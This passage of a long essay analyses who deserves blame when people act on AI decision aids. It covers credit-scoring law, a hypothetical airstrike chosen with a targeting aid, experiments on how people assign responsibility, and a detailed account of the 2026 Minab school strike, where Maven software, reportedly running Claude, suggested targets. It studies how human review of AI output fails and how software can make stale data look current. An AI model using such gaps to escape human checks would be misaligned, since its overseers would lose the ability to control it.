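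SCHUFA and the maker of COMPAS both kept their weights secret. The European court took this secrecy as a reason to treat SCHUFA's score as a decision, so that the applicant could demand an explanation from the company that had one. The Wisconsin court allowed the COMPAS weights to stay secret and told judges to be careful with the scores.

### Two loan officers

Suppose two loan officers each receive 100 applications with low credit scores, and each refuses 97. Officer A reads every file and finds that 97 applicants have unpaid debts and the other three have low scores because of clerical errors. Officer B looks only at the scores and approves three applicants by mistake.

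A refusal rate like the one in the SCHUFA case doesn't show how these officers differ, for the same reason that an approval rate didn't show how the two target reviewers differed. A court could ask whether Officer A "draws strongly" on the scores, but it would need evidence about how she works. The AI Act's exemption is unavailable in both cases because the score profiles people. If the FDA's fourth criterion applied to banks, the result would also be the same for both officers, because the criterion depends on what the software is intended to let them review.

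The rule in *Loomis* might separate the two officers if Officer B could find no other grounds for her refusals. But most people with low scores probably have something unfavourable in their files, so she could look for it afterwards and write it down. The British test separates the officers most directly, because it depends on whether a person considered the case before the decision took effect. Under it, Officer A's 97 refusals would count as hers and Officer B's as automated. Its weakness is that somebody must find out what each officer did. The ICO advises organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved, but Officer B could tick a box marked "file reviewed" without reading the file.

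### Why the label doesn't settle blame

Officer B may be to blame for her refusals even if the British test classifies them as solely automated. Her inattention is the reason for that classification, and it is also a good reason to blame her if she had time to read the files and knew that she should. The less attention an operator pays, the stronger the legal case that software made the decision, but the operator may also be more to blame. By contrast, if Officer A refused someone because of a forged record that she had no reason to suspect, the decision would be legally human, but she might deserve no blame at all.

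Data protection law uses these classifications to determine who must explain a decision and whether the person affected can challenge it, while the FDA uses them to choose which products to regulate. Neither purpose requires anyone to establish what an operator knew or whether she had taken responsibility for the way she decides. Criminal law and the law of war come closer to assessing moral blame, since liability often depends on what a person knew and intended.

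Legislators can also change how a decision is classified without changing how it is made. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a British minister may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. If a regulation declared that glancing at a score was enough, Officer B's next refusal would legally be a human decision, even though she would have read no more of the file than before and the applicant would have just as much reason to resent it.

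The law can still affect blame indirectly, by setting out people's duties and what they should watch for. A hiring manager who knows that the rules require a proper look at every candidate has less excuse for skipping those marked red. If the employer gives that manager one afternoon to review 400 applications, much of the blame belongs to the employer.

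## Who is to blame under each answer?

A person can deserve blame for a decision that somebody else made, as when an employer rushes a hiring manager. Zeiser points out that the person whose values a decision reflects, the person who can justify it, and the person who deserves praise or blame for it may be different people. A manager sometimes takes the blame for an employee's decision. A doctor who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify a diagnosis but still deserve blame for her negligence.

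So even if we knew what decided on the strike against the block of flats, we would still have to ask what each person could have known and controlled. The input view and the joint view differ on where control lies, but this difference affects who is to blame less often than one might expect.

### Four versions of the strike

Aircraft bomb the flats in all four versions of this case. In the first, the picture shows washing on the balconies and the reviewer has five minutes to study it, but she approves without looking. In the second, she studies the picture closely, but it shows no sign of the families, the aid can't detect such signs, and she can't see why it labelled the building a "command post". In the third, the washing is visible, but her commander allows ten seconds per building. In the fourth, the aid correctly labels the building a home and advises against a strike, but she overrules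 it.

| Case | View | Reviewer (operator) | Commander or employer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless approval | Input | To blame for deliberating badly | To blame for tolerating careless reviews | To blame if careless in building the aid |
| | Joint | To blame for choosing to rely on the aid unchecked | To blame for letting unchecked reliance become routine | Same |
| Careful approval of a wrong, opaque recommendation | Input | Excused by ignorance | To blame if a reasonable check would have exposed the blind spot | To blame for hiding the blind spot or not looking for it |
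| | Joint | Responsible only if she owns the shared mechanism | Responsible if the commander owns it | Responsible if the developer owns it |
| Approval under an imposed time limit | Input | Largely excused, since she had no chance to look properly | To blame for the limit | To blame if the design forces the pace |
| | Joint | Largely excused, since she didn't choose the process | To blame for imposing a process that misses families | Same |
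| Rejection of a correct recommendation | Input | To blame if she had poor reasons for overruling the aid | To blame for withholding the aid's record from her | To blame for withholding grounds that would have changed her mind |
| | Joint | Same, since she did the weighing | Same | Same |

In the careless approval, the reviewer is to blame on both views, but for different things. On the input view, her fault was pressing the button without looking. On the joint view, she may not have deliberated about the building at all, so her fault was choosing earlier to rely on the aid, just as a drunk driver is at fault for choosing to drink.

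The difference could matter if she had hardly made such a choice. If it is her first morning and an instructor has told her that the labels need no checking, much of the blame for her reliance belongs to the instructor. A defender of the joint view can still blame her a little, because she could have started deliberating when the picture appeared.

Tracing a fault back in time can also lead to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a driver whose tea somebody has drugged. They also cite Frances Kamm's discussion of Jim, who must choose one prisoner to be shot or a captain will have them all shot. Kamm holds that the captain makes the threat and bears the responsibility. A commander who imposes a ten-second limit similarly creates the reviewer's predicament. But the reviewer may have an option that Jim lacks, because she may be able to reject every building she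 can't check in time. If rejecting a building only delays a strike, she should reject it. Her excuse is much better if her superiors punish reviewers who fall behind.

When the reviewer rejects the aid's output, the input view applies instead of the joint view. The software is part of what decides only if the operator doesn't weigh the case again, and a reviewer who overrules the aid has weighed it again, however badly. Someone might reply that the reviewer and the aid still formed one process, which detected the families and then ignored them. But the reviewer ignored them, so she is still the person whose reasons we need to examine.

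### When the reviewer was careful

The two views assign blame differently when a reviewer does her job well but approves a wrong recommendation whose grounds she can't see. On the input view, her ignorance excuses her, and we look for the people who should have supplied the missing fact. On the joint view, the mechanism she shares with the AI failed, and we must ask who owns it.

Finding the mechanism's owner may not be enough to settle who is to blame. By Fischer and Ravizza's original definition, the mechanism could count as moderately reasons-responsive despite its blind spot, and its owner would then be responsible for the strike. But if Todd and Tognazzini are right to excuse Tony, this owner has the same excuse. We must then examine the decision to put the aid into service, which leads us to the commander and the developer, as it does under the input view.

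The two views still differ over what a warning would fix. Suppose the developer prints "does not detect civilians" beside every label. On the input view, this corrects much of what was wrong with the reviewer's information. She can no longer claim that she didn't know about the blind spot, and the developer has a better defence. On the joint view, the warning alone fixes nothing, because neither the picture nor the aid can show her the families. The process still approves strikes on homes unless she responds to the warning by refusing or finding another source. A defender of the input view can also blame a commander who keeps using the aid, but must treat that as a separate fault from any in the reviewer's decision.

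### Owning a shared mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, which concerns what a person believes about herself and on what evidence, is hard to apply to a mechanism that includes software. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a person who decides an important matter by tossing an ordinary coin can't blame the coin. If somebody had secretly given her a two-headed coin, she would still be responsible for leaving the matter to chance, but not for the fact that tails could never come up, because she never accepted that.

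A reviewer could be in this position even if everything the developer told her was true. Suppose the developer says that the aid mistakes 10 per cent of homes for command posts, and she accepts this. The developer tested the aid on 1,000 houses and 100 blocks of flats, and it got 50 of the houses and 60 of the blocks wrong. That makes 110 mistakes in 1,100 homes, or 10 per cent. She has taken responsibility for a process that is wrong about one home in ten, but not for one that is wrong about most blocks of flats. If the developer knew the separate figures and left them out, the developer is to blame for the difference.

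Practice can help people to own a mechanism. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* adapts Fischer and Ravizza's idea to devices that turn brain signals into speech, in which a language model may fill in sounds the device has trouble recognising. Using such a device is a skill that takes time to learn, and part of owning it is forming beliefs about how reliably it responds to one's reasons. A user who hears the device say something she didn't mean can revise those beliefs. A reviewer who never learns what was in the buildings she approved gets no such correction, and after years of work she may be more confident but no better informed.

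The commander, who chose the aid, the staff and the pace, may seem a better candidate for blame, but would need to know a great deal. Following the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list some of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the enemy could tamper with the software, whether staff could switch the weapon off at once, and how well the staff are trained. A targeting aid raises similar questions. A regulation can make commanders legally answerable even if they lack this knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also doubt that a system is under meaningful human control if commanders don't feel that its actions are their own.

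It is also odd to take responsibility for a mechanism that depends on another person's thinking. The commander can take responsibility for the procedure the reviewer follows. But if the reviewer ignores it out of spite, that is her own doing, and the commander answers for it only as her supervisor.

Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement), argues that ownership and responsiveness together are still not enough for an agent to guide an action. The counterexample is an agent who acts intentionally, through a responsive process they have taken responsibility for, but who intuitively doesn't guide the action.

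Decision support offers a case with the same structure. An aid might notice signs of families better than any person could. Its reviewer might understand it well, accept that others may blame her for its results, and approve whatever it recommends. She and the aid together seem to satisfy both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. Yet she resembles a taxi passenger who hired a good driver and chose the destination but isn't steering.

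Ovenden assumes that having guidance control over an action means actually guiding it. Fischer could reply that "guidance control" is just a name for whatever control responsibility requires. But he introduced the idea with a driver steering a car, so giving up the ordinary meaning of "guidance" would make the theory less intuitive. If Ovenden is right, the reviewer who owns a joint mechanism must answer for adopting it and for continuing to use it, but it doesn't follow that she guided each strike.

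### Scapegoats and gaps

The input view could turn operators into scapegoats. Faas and colleagues warn that this can happen to an overseer whose choices an AI has narrowed. They cite M. C. Elish's work on "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for a machine's failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

The input view doesn't imply that operators deserve this. On that view, the careful reviewer has a full excuse, and the hurried one has an excuse for most of what she missed. Scapegoating a reviewer means claiming not only that she decided but that she alone is to blame. Organisations have a motive to claim this, because disciplining one reviewer is easier than withdrawing an aid that a whole headquarters depends on. An inquiry can guard against scapegoating by establishing what she could have seen on her screen in the time she had, before it considers what she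 approved.

The opposite worry about the joint view is that blame will spread among the reviewer, the commander and the developer until nobody carries much of it. But sharing blame doesn't necessarily reduce each person's part. If two people roll a boulder onto a road and it kills a driver, neither deserves only half the blame of someone who rolled it alone. The practical danger is that the reviewer, the commander and the developer can each truthfully say that others contributed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition addresses this by requiring the results to be traceable to at least one person.

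A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* introduces the problem with a driver whose car loses a wheel. She is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and couldn't have foreseen the fault. Andreas Matthias argued that the users, designers and owners of machines that keep learning can all be in her position, because the machines' behaviour changes and is hard to predict. It also makes little sense to blame the machine, so there is nobody left to blame.

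Many apparent gaps in responsibility disappear when we look at what each person did. The tracing condition requires one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility. Perhaps nobody meets that condition when programmers leave a weapon's use to commanders who overrate it. But the programmers may still be to blame for keeping quiet if they saw that the commanders were overconfident, and the commanders may be to blame for a different failure if they never asked.

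There is a real gap only if everybody took reasonable care. Perhaps the developer tested the aid on thousands of homes, the commander studied the results, the reviewer examined the picture, and the fault appeared only in a type of building that nobody had thought to test. On both views, nobody is to blame for the strike. The strike still differs from the lost wheel, because somebody chose to let software assess which buildings to bomb, and the survivors may reasonably want that person to answer for it.

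Zeiser mentions a proposal for such cases called "blank check responsibility", in which someone agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. A general who did this would have to apologise, arrange compensation and perhaps resign. That would give the survivors someone to hold to account, but the general's promise wouldn't make anyone more to blame for an undetectable fault.

### How people assign responsibility

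People often assign blame as if there were a fixed amount of it, though there isn't. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 746 people read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility while another car approached. An AI assistant, which warned the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, was either active or inactive. Participants rated responsibility from −100 to 100. When there was a crash, they rated the driver 28 points lower and the assistant 47 points higher if the assistant was active. The type of warning made no difference. Participants divided responsibility this way even though they described the assistant as a tool.

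In a follow-up with 194 people, the warning device contained no AI, and Longin and colleagues found no reliable sharing of responsibility between the driver and the device. They conclude that people share responsibility with a tool only when it involves AI. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the driver's average rating was still 17 points lower when the ordinary device was active, and the smaller follow-up was less likely to detect a difference. However, the device's rating didn't rise, which fits their conclusion.

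*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) found a similar shift among 300 people who read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating facts. In one version, an AI only searched and organised the documents. In another, it recommended an outcome that a human reviewer could inspect and change. In the third, it did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, while their ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. The more the AI did, the less participants thought the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgement.

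This apparent support for the joint view has another possible explanation, because the versions differed in several ways at once. As the AI took on more work, the reviewer had less authority and fewer chances to intervene, so participants may have excused her for having less power, as a defender of the input view would. The main ratings also covered only the reviewer and the AI, not the institution that gave the reviewer such a limited job.

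In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible for a crash. Those left with a single action felt less responsible themselves, but they did not hold the developer more responsible, even though the developer had built the system that restricted them. They also felt they had known less and done less to cause the crash, which are reasonable grounds for an excuse on either view.

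Overruling an AI can make people judge an operator more harshly. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two cases, one in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain and one in which she had missed an abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). According to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a post by the radiology company AZmed, 72.9 per cent of jurors found against the radiologist when an AI had flagged what she missed. Jurors were more lenient when the AI had missed it too.

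They were also less severe on a radiologist who disagreed with the AI when told the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* This makes sense, because error rates help show how likely a flag was to be right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of them along with 49 healthy scans. Only about 27 per cent of its 67 flags are right. A radiologist who dismissed one of the 18 correct flags made a mistake, but any given flag was more likely to be wrong than right. A juror who knows only that the AI was right this time may think she ignored a nearly certain diagnosis.

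Jurors also consider whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a 2026 follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. They were less inclined to hold the radiologist liable if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result than if the radiologist had read it only afterwards, even though reading it twice meant missing the bleed twice. Jurors may have taken the first reading, made without the AI, as evidence of care, which would be a good reason for leniency. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether two readings would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

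An AI's agreement can protect a doctor even when the treatment is unusual. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision to accept or reject an AI's advice had harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy.

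In two of the versions, the doctor gives the same non-standard dose and the same harm follows. The doctor is following the AI's advice in the first version and rejecting its advice to give the standard dose in the second. Americans rated the decision's reasonableness 5.16 out of 7 in the first version and 4.74 in the second. German physicians rated the two decisions about three-quarters of a point apart, and the German public did not clearly distinguish between them. The input view explains the American and physicians' ratings well. If the AI's advice is evidence, a doctor has one more reason to depart from standard care when the AI supports doing so.

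### Why ratings don't settle who deserves blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* describes a theory of responsibility as an account of when praise or blame would be appropriate. A survey measures when people actually praise or blame, which they may do inappropriately. Longin and colleagues' participants gave the active AI 86 points more responsibility for avoiding a crash than for failing to prevent one, although it provided the same kind of warning in both cases. The difference may reflect how people feel about good and bad luck more than what the AI contributed.

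The drone experiment shows a similar problem with feelings of responsibility. Faas and colleagues designed the last emergency so that the drone would crash whatever participants did, although some actions seemed plausible. Presumably, some participants who felt responsible afterwards had thought carefully and chosen a sensible action, and neither view gives a reason to blame them for the crash.

The wording of the questions adds to the difficulty. Participants rated statements such as "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone." Faas and colleagues infer that people treated the AI as a moral agent, but someone could agree with the statement and mean only that the system caused the crash, as a hurricane might cause a tree to fall. The mock jurors judged legal liability, which is a different question, since a radiologist can be liable for an honest mistake that few people would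 resent.

Philosophers can't simply ignore such findings, because they also rely on judgements about cases. Fischer and Ravizza hold Fred responsible and excuse Judith largely because that seems right to them. If most people disagreed after understanding both cases, that would be some evidence against the theory. But Fischer and Ravizza should also be able to explain what distinguishes Fred from Judith, and their explanation has to work for other cases. Someone who blames a radiologist more because an AI flagged the scan should be able to give a similar explanation. "She had a warning and ignored it" might be a good one, if she knew how often such warnings were right.

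## What does the Minab school strike show?

The Minab school strike is the real case that most resembles the imagined strike on the flats. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in the south of the country. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An American analyst had identified the building as a school years earlier, but the warning apparently never reached the people who chose the target, and the military's targeting data still showed the building as part of a naval base.

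### How the school became a target

The school building was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes how the school was separated from the compound between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up between the two, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three entrances of its own for the public. It also had blue and pink walls and a playing area marked out on the tarmac for sports. Satellite images confirm the separation, which is the best-established part of the story.

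The following details come from unnamed officials. One told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. According to the agency's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, too few people in other military and intelligence offices learned of this, and the staff who developed targets did not know. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, blames computer systems that did not exchange information and the fact that the analyst's note was missed.

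The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the target data, still classified the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly created coordinates from this data without checking that it was current. Futurism, citing the New York Times, attributes this account to people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry.

The software's role is much less clear. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. Staff can use it to plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days, and it can suggest targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. By late September, the Pentagon had published nothing showing whether the school was one of them.

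Maven may not have needed to find the compound. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) reports that the compound was probably on a list of targets that the military had compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine this list, and staff would have removed the school if anyone had identified it. But Maven could still have recommended a target from the list, so both accounts could be true.

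Albergotti's sources said that people would also have reviewed the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed anything odd, they would usually ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one. This procedure is weak because reviewers asked for the comparison, the best way to detect a change, only if they already suspected one.

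On the morning of the strike, staff at the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Investigators for the UN Human Rights Council found that the school was hit between 10.30 and 11.30, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). They concluded that two munitions struck it a short time apart, the second hitting the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. Just Security's analysis puts the number of missiles at three, and the Associated Press could not verify the number.

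Weapons experts identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. The preliminary inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible. President Trump first blamed Iran, and about four months after the strike he still said, "I don't think it was us."

Counts of the dead differ. The UN investigators give at least 156. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 people, 123 of them children, and thinks the total could be as high as 168, the figure in Iranian state media. In March, Turse (2026) gave a figure of at least 175 in *Pentagon Report*. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet when the war began, and the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable.

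### Competing accounts of blame

The Pentagon could settle some of these questions by publishing its inquiry. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers had called for this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said only that the report will come out at the appropriate time. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the department took responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

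Officials familiar with the inquiry's findings described them to Bloomberg in September. Chennamkulath (2026) summarises their account in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* and notes that the full investigation was still unpublished on 24 September. The main accounts compare as follows.

| Account | What went wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March (Albergotti) | Human analysts missed changes at the site or failed to record them for targeting. AI was not to blame and might have caught the mistake. | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign |
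| Associated Press, about four months after the strike (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | One analyst's discovery did not reach the staff who developed targets. Cuts to civilian protection may have contributed. | A US official, former Pentagon staff, researchers and a resident of Minab |
| Bloomberg, September (Chennamkulath) | Intelligence was outdated, the classification was wrong, staff had too little time and they relied heavily on AI-enabled systems. | Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry |
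| UN investigators, September (YAC News) | The United States aimed at the school building and committed a war crime. | Satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and interviews |

Semafor's and Bloomberg's sources may be explaining different things when they seem to contradict each other about AI. The mistake in the database could be entirely human, as Semafor's sources said, and people could still have failed to catch it because they relied too much on software. Where the accounts do conflict, Bloomberg's sources are probably better placed to know, because they were describing an inquiry's findings, while much of what Semafor's sources said was about how the military usually selects targets.

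The accounts also differ on how easy the mistake was to see. Albergotti calls the changes in the satellite pictures subtle and says reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared new pictures with old ones. Just Security's analysis treats the painted walls and the sports field as strong signs of a school. If these were plain in a current picture, reviewers who looked at one should have stopped without needing an older picture. A reviewer who saw only a wide view of the compound might have missed them.

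Officials told the New York Times that the strike was ultimately a "human error", whatever the inquiry found about AI. They may be right about blame, since people built the database, chose the software and approved the strike. But calling it human error without knowing what the software did doesn't explain how the decision was made. Every fault could be human whether the officers studied the building themselves or left that to Maven.

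### Was the fault in the data?

In the notation used earlier, the aid's output is *A(w)*, which depends on the state of the world, *w*. If Maven only passed on an old record, *r*, from the DIA's database, its output was instead *A(r)*. That output would have been the same whether the building was still a barracks, had become a school or had burned down. The officers could have learned about the children only from their other evidence, *E(w)*, such as a recent picture.

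The input view describes this well. The officers acted on false information that the software merely passed on, like the French police whose computer wrongly listed a car as stolen. This kind of mistake can happen without AI. Just Security's analysis cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly caused by an outdated map. One can identify the map's error without settling whether the map was part of the deciding mechanism.

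The joint view becomes more plausible if Maven's recommendation replaced verification. Officers may have assumed that any site in Maven had already been checked, and so never looked at a current picture. In that case, neither their own evidence nor anything that happened to the building after the record was made could have affected the decision.

Even this would not be enough, because the joint view also requires the software to have done some weighing. If Maven merely copied a label, neither the software nor the officers weighed the evidence that the building was a school, and calling them a joint mechanism would not change that. Maven would have to have done more, such as picking this building out of thousands or ranking it above others. We can't tell from the phrase "heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems" whether it did.

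Software can also make a bad record more convincing without weighing anything. Just Security's analysis suggests that Maven or a similar tool may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. An officer who found a ten-year-old entry in a paper file might ask for a newer one. The same entry could look current on a screen beside the morning's radar data, particularly if the screen didn't show its date. This also fits the input view, because misleading presentation is a fault in the information an operator receives. But the screen's designers would then share the blame with whoever let the database go out of date.

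Several layers of review might not have caught the mistake if they all relied on the same database. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 10 whose records are out of date. If three reviewers check the list independently and each catches half of the mistakes that reach them, about one mistake will remain. But if all three consult only the database, they will miss all 10, because each will confirm only that the target matches its record. Just Security's analysis makes this point about military lawyers, whose review could not have exposed the mistake if it relied on the same DIA classification.

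The failure looks worse if the mechanism includes the analyst and the DIA as well as the officers at Central Command. On their own, those officers might well have responded to the right reason, since they would have taken a school off the list as soon as they learned of it. But someone in the American military already knew about the school. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant facts, and the military failed to respond to one it had held for about seven years.

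Time pressure may have contributed, since Bloomberg's sources mentioned compressed schedules. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a wider worry that people have less and less time to review AI-suggested targets, though it calls AI's role at Minab unclear. Haste is a poor excuse for the institution, because the building had stood in the same place for years and anyone who maintained the list could have checked it long before the war, even if an officer on the first morning could not.

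Former Pentagon staff described a decision of that kind to the Associated Press. They said Hegseth's deep cuts to an office for protecting civilians had stopped it from updating the list of schools, hospitals and other sites that the military must not strike. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, said it was well known that the list was out of date. If so, some of the responsibility belongs to people who took no part in choosing the target, whichever view is correct. Nobody has shown that an updated list would have included this school, but the cuts removed one chance of catching the mistake.

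The inquiry could narrow the possibilities. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Investigators could ask which pictures the officers opened, what Maven displayed, and whether the officers knew how old the classification was. Until the answers are public, the Minab strike could fit any of the first three versions of the imagined strike on the flats, from careless approval to hurried approval.

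### Intent and dereliction of duty

The UN investigators reported on 17 September that they had "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they found that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit accidentally in an attack on the base. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

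An officer can deliberately send a missile to a school's coordinates while believing that they mark a naval facility. Herbert, the personnel manager with the biased software, was in a similar position when he rejected April. The finding about the point of impact therefore rules out a stray missile, but it doesn't show that anyone knew about the children.

Just Security's analysis, written before the UN report, explains that intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects is a crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. The statute normally requires intent and knowledge, so proving that an officer should have known the target was civilian is not enough. Military commanders can be liable for crimes by their forces that they should have known about, but only if someone under their command committed a crime. Relying on an outdated database entry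 that nobody in the targeting chain recognised as wrong falls well short of the required intent.

The UN investigators used a lower standard. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes their conclusion that the United States acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" and that its failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A person can be reckless about hitting a school without knowing that the building is a school, if they know their information may be bad.

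Bryant's claim that the list of protected sites was known to be out of date somewhat supports this charge against the institution. It supports a charge against any particular officer much less, because that officer might not have known what Bryant's office knew. The investigators probably had little evidence of what individual officers knew. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that they wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

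The law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. This rule appears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined, but it also binds the United States as customary law. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. According to Just Security's analysis, it is hard to see how relying on data that was years out of date could meet the standard, when the target could not move and unclassified satellite pictures showed the change. A state can break this rule even if nobody intended to attack civilians and no individual committed a war crime.

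The analysis suggests that individuals could be charged with dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. American targeting doctrine seems to impose such a duty, since it requires officers to use current data and consult all kinds of intelligence instead of simply accepting a database's classification.

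This charge has the advantage that a court would not have to choose between the input view and the joint view of the software's role. Suppose one officer glanced at the building and failed to check its status, while another never considered the building because Maven had recommended it as a target. Only the first officer deliberated, and did so badly, but a court could convict either of them because both failed to verify the target.

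A dereliction charge has difficulties too. Article 92 covers only uniformed service members, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst, a civilian official who cut the staff or an engineer at Palantir. The prosecutor must also tie the failure to a particular person. If Central Command's procedures led officers to believe that somebody else had verified every entry, those officers would have a reasonable defence, and attention should turn to whoever wrote the procedures. Just Security's analysis describes the failure as more systemic than individual, which makes a conviction less likely than its discussion of Article 92 might suggest.

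### More checking by AI

According to The Decoder, AI is now supposed to close the gaps in targeting that the inquiry exposed. Albergotti argues that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information than human analysts. A closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. If software compared every site on the target list with recent images, the check would not depend on an analyst first suspecting an error.

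The software would need evidence that the database lacks. If it had access only to the DIA's classification, it would confirm the mistake, as the lawyers might have. It would also need to look for the right things, since a program that detects new walls might miss a barracks that became a school without any building work. Access to the analyst's note would help only if the software treated one analyst's observation as a reason to question an official record.

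Reviewers might also look less carefully once software had checked a site, as the mammogram readers may have done when a tool marked nothing. At Minab, an old classification may have made a fresh look seem unnecessary, and a software report of no change could have the same effect. Central Command could reduce this risk by showing reviewers the dated old and new pictures side by side and having them record the building's use before they see the software's answer.
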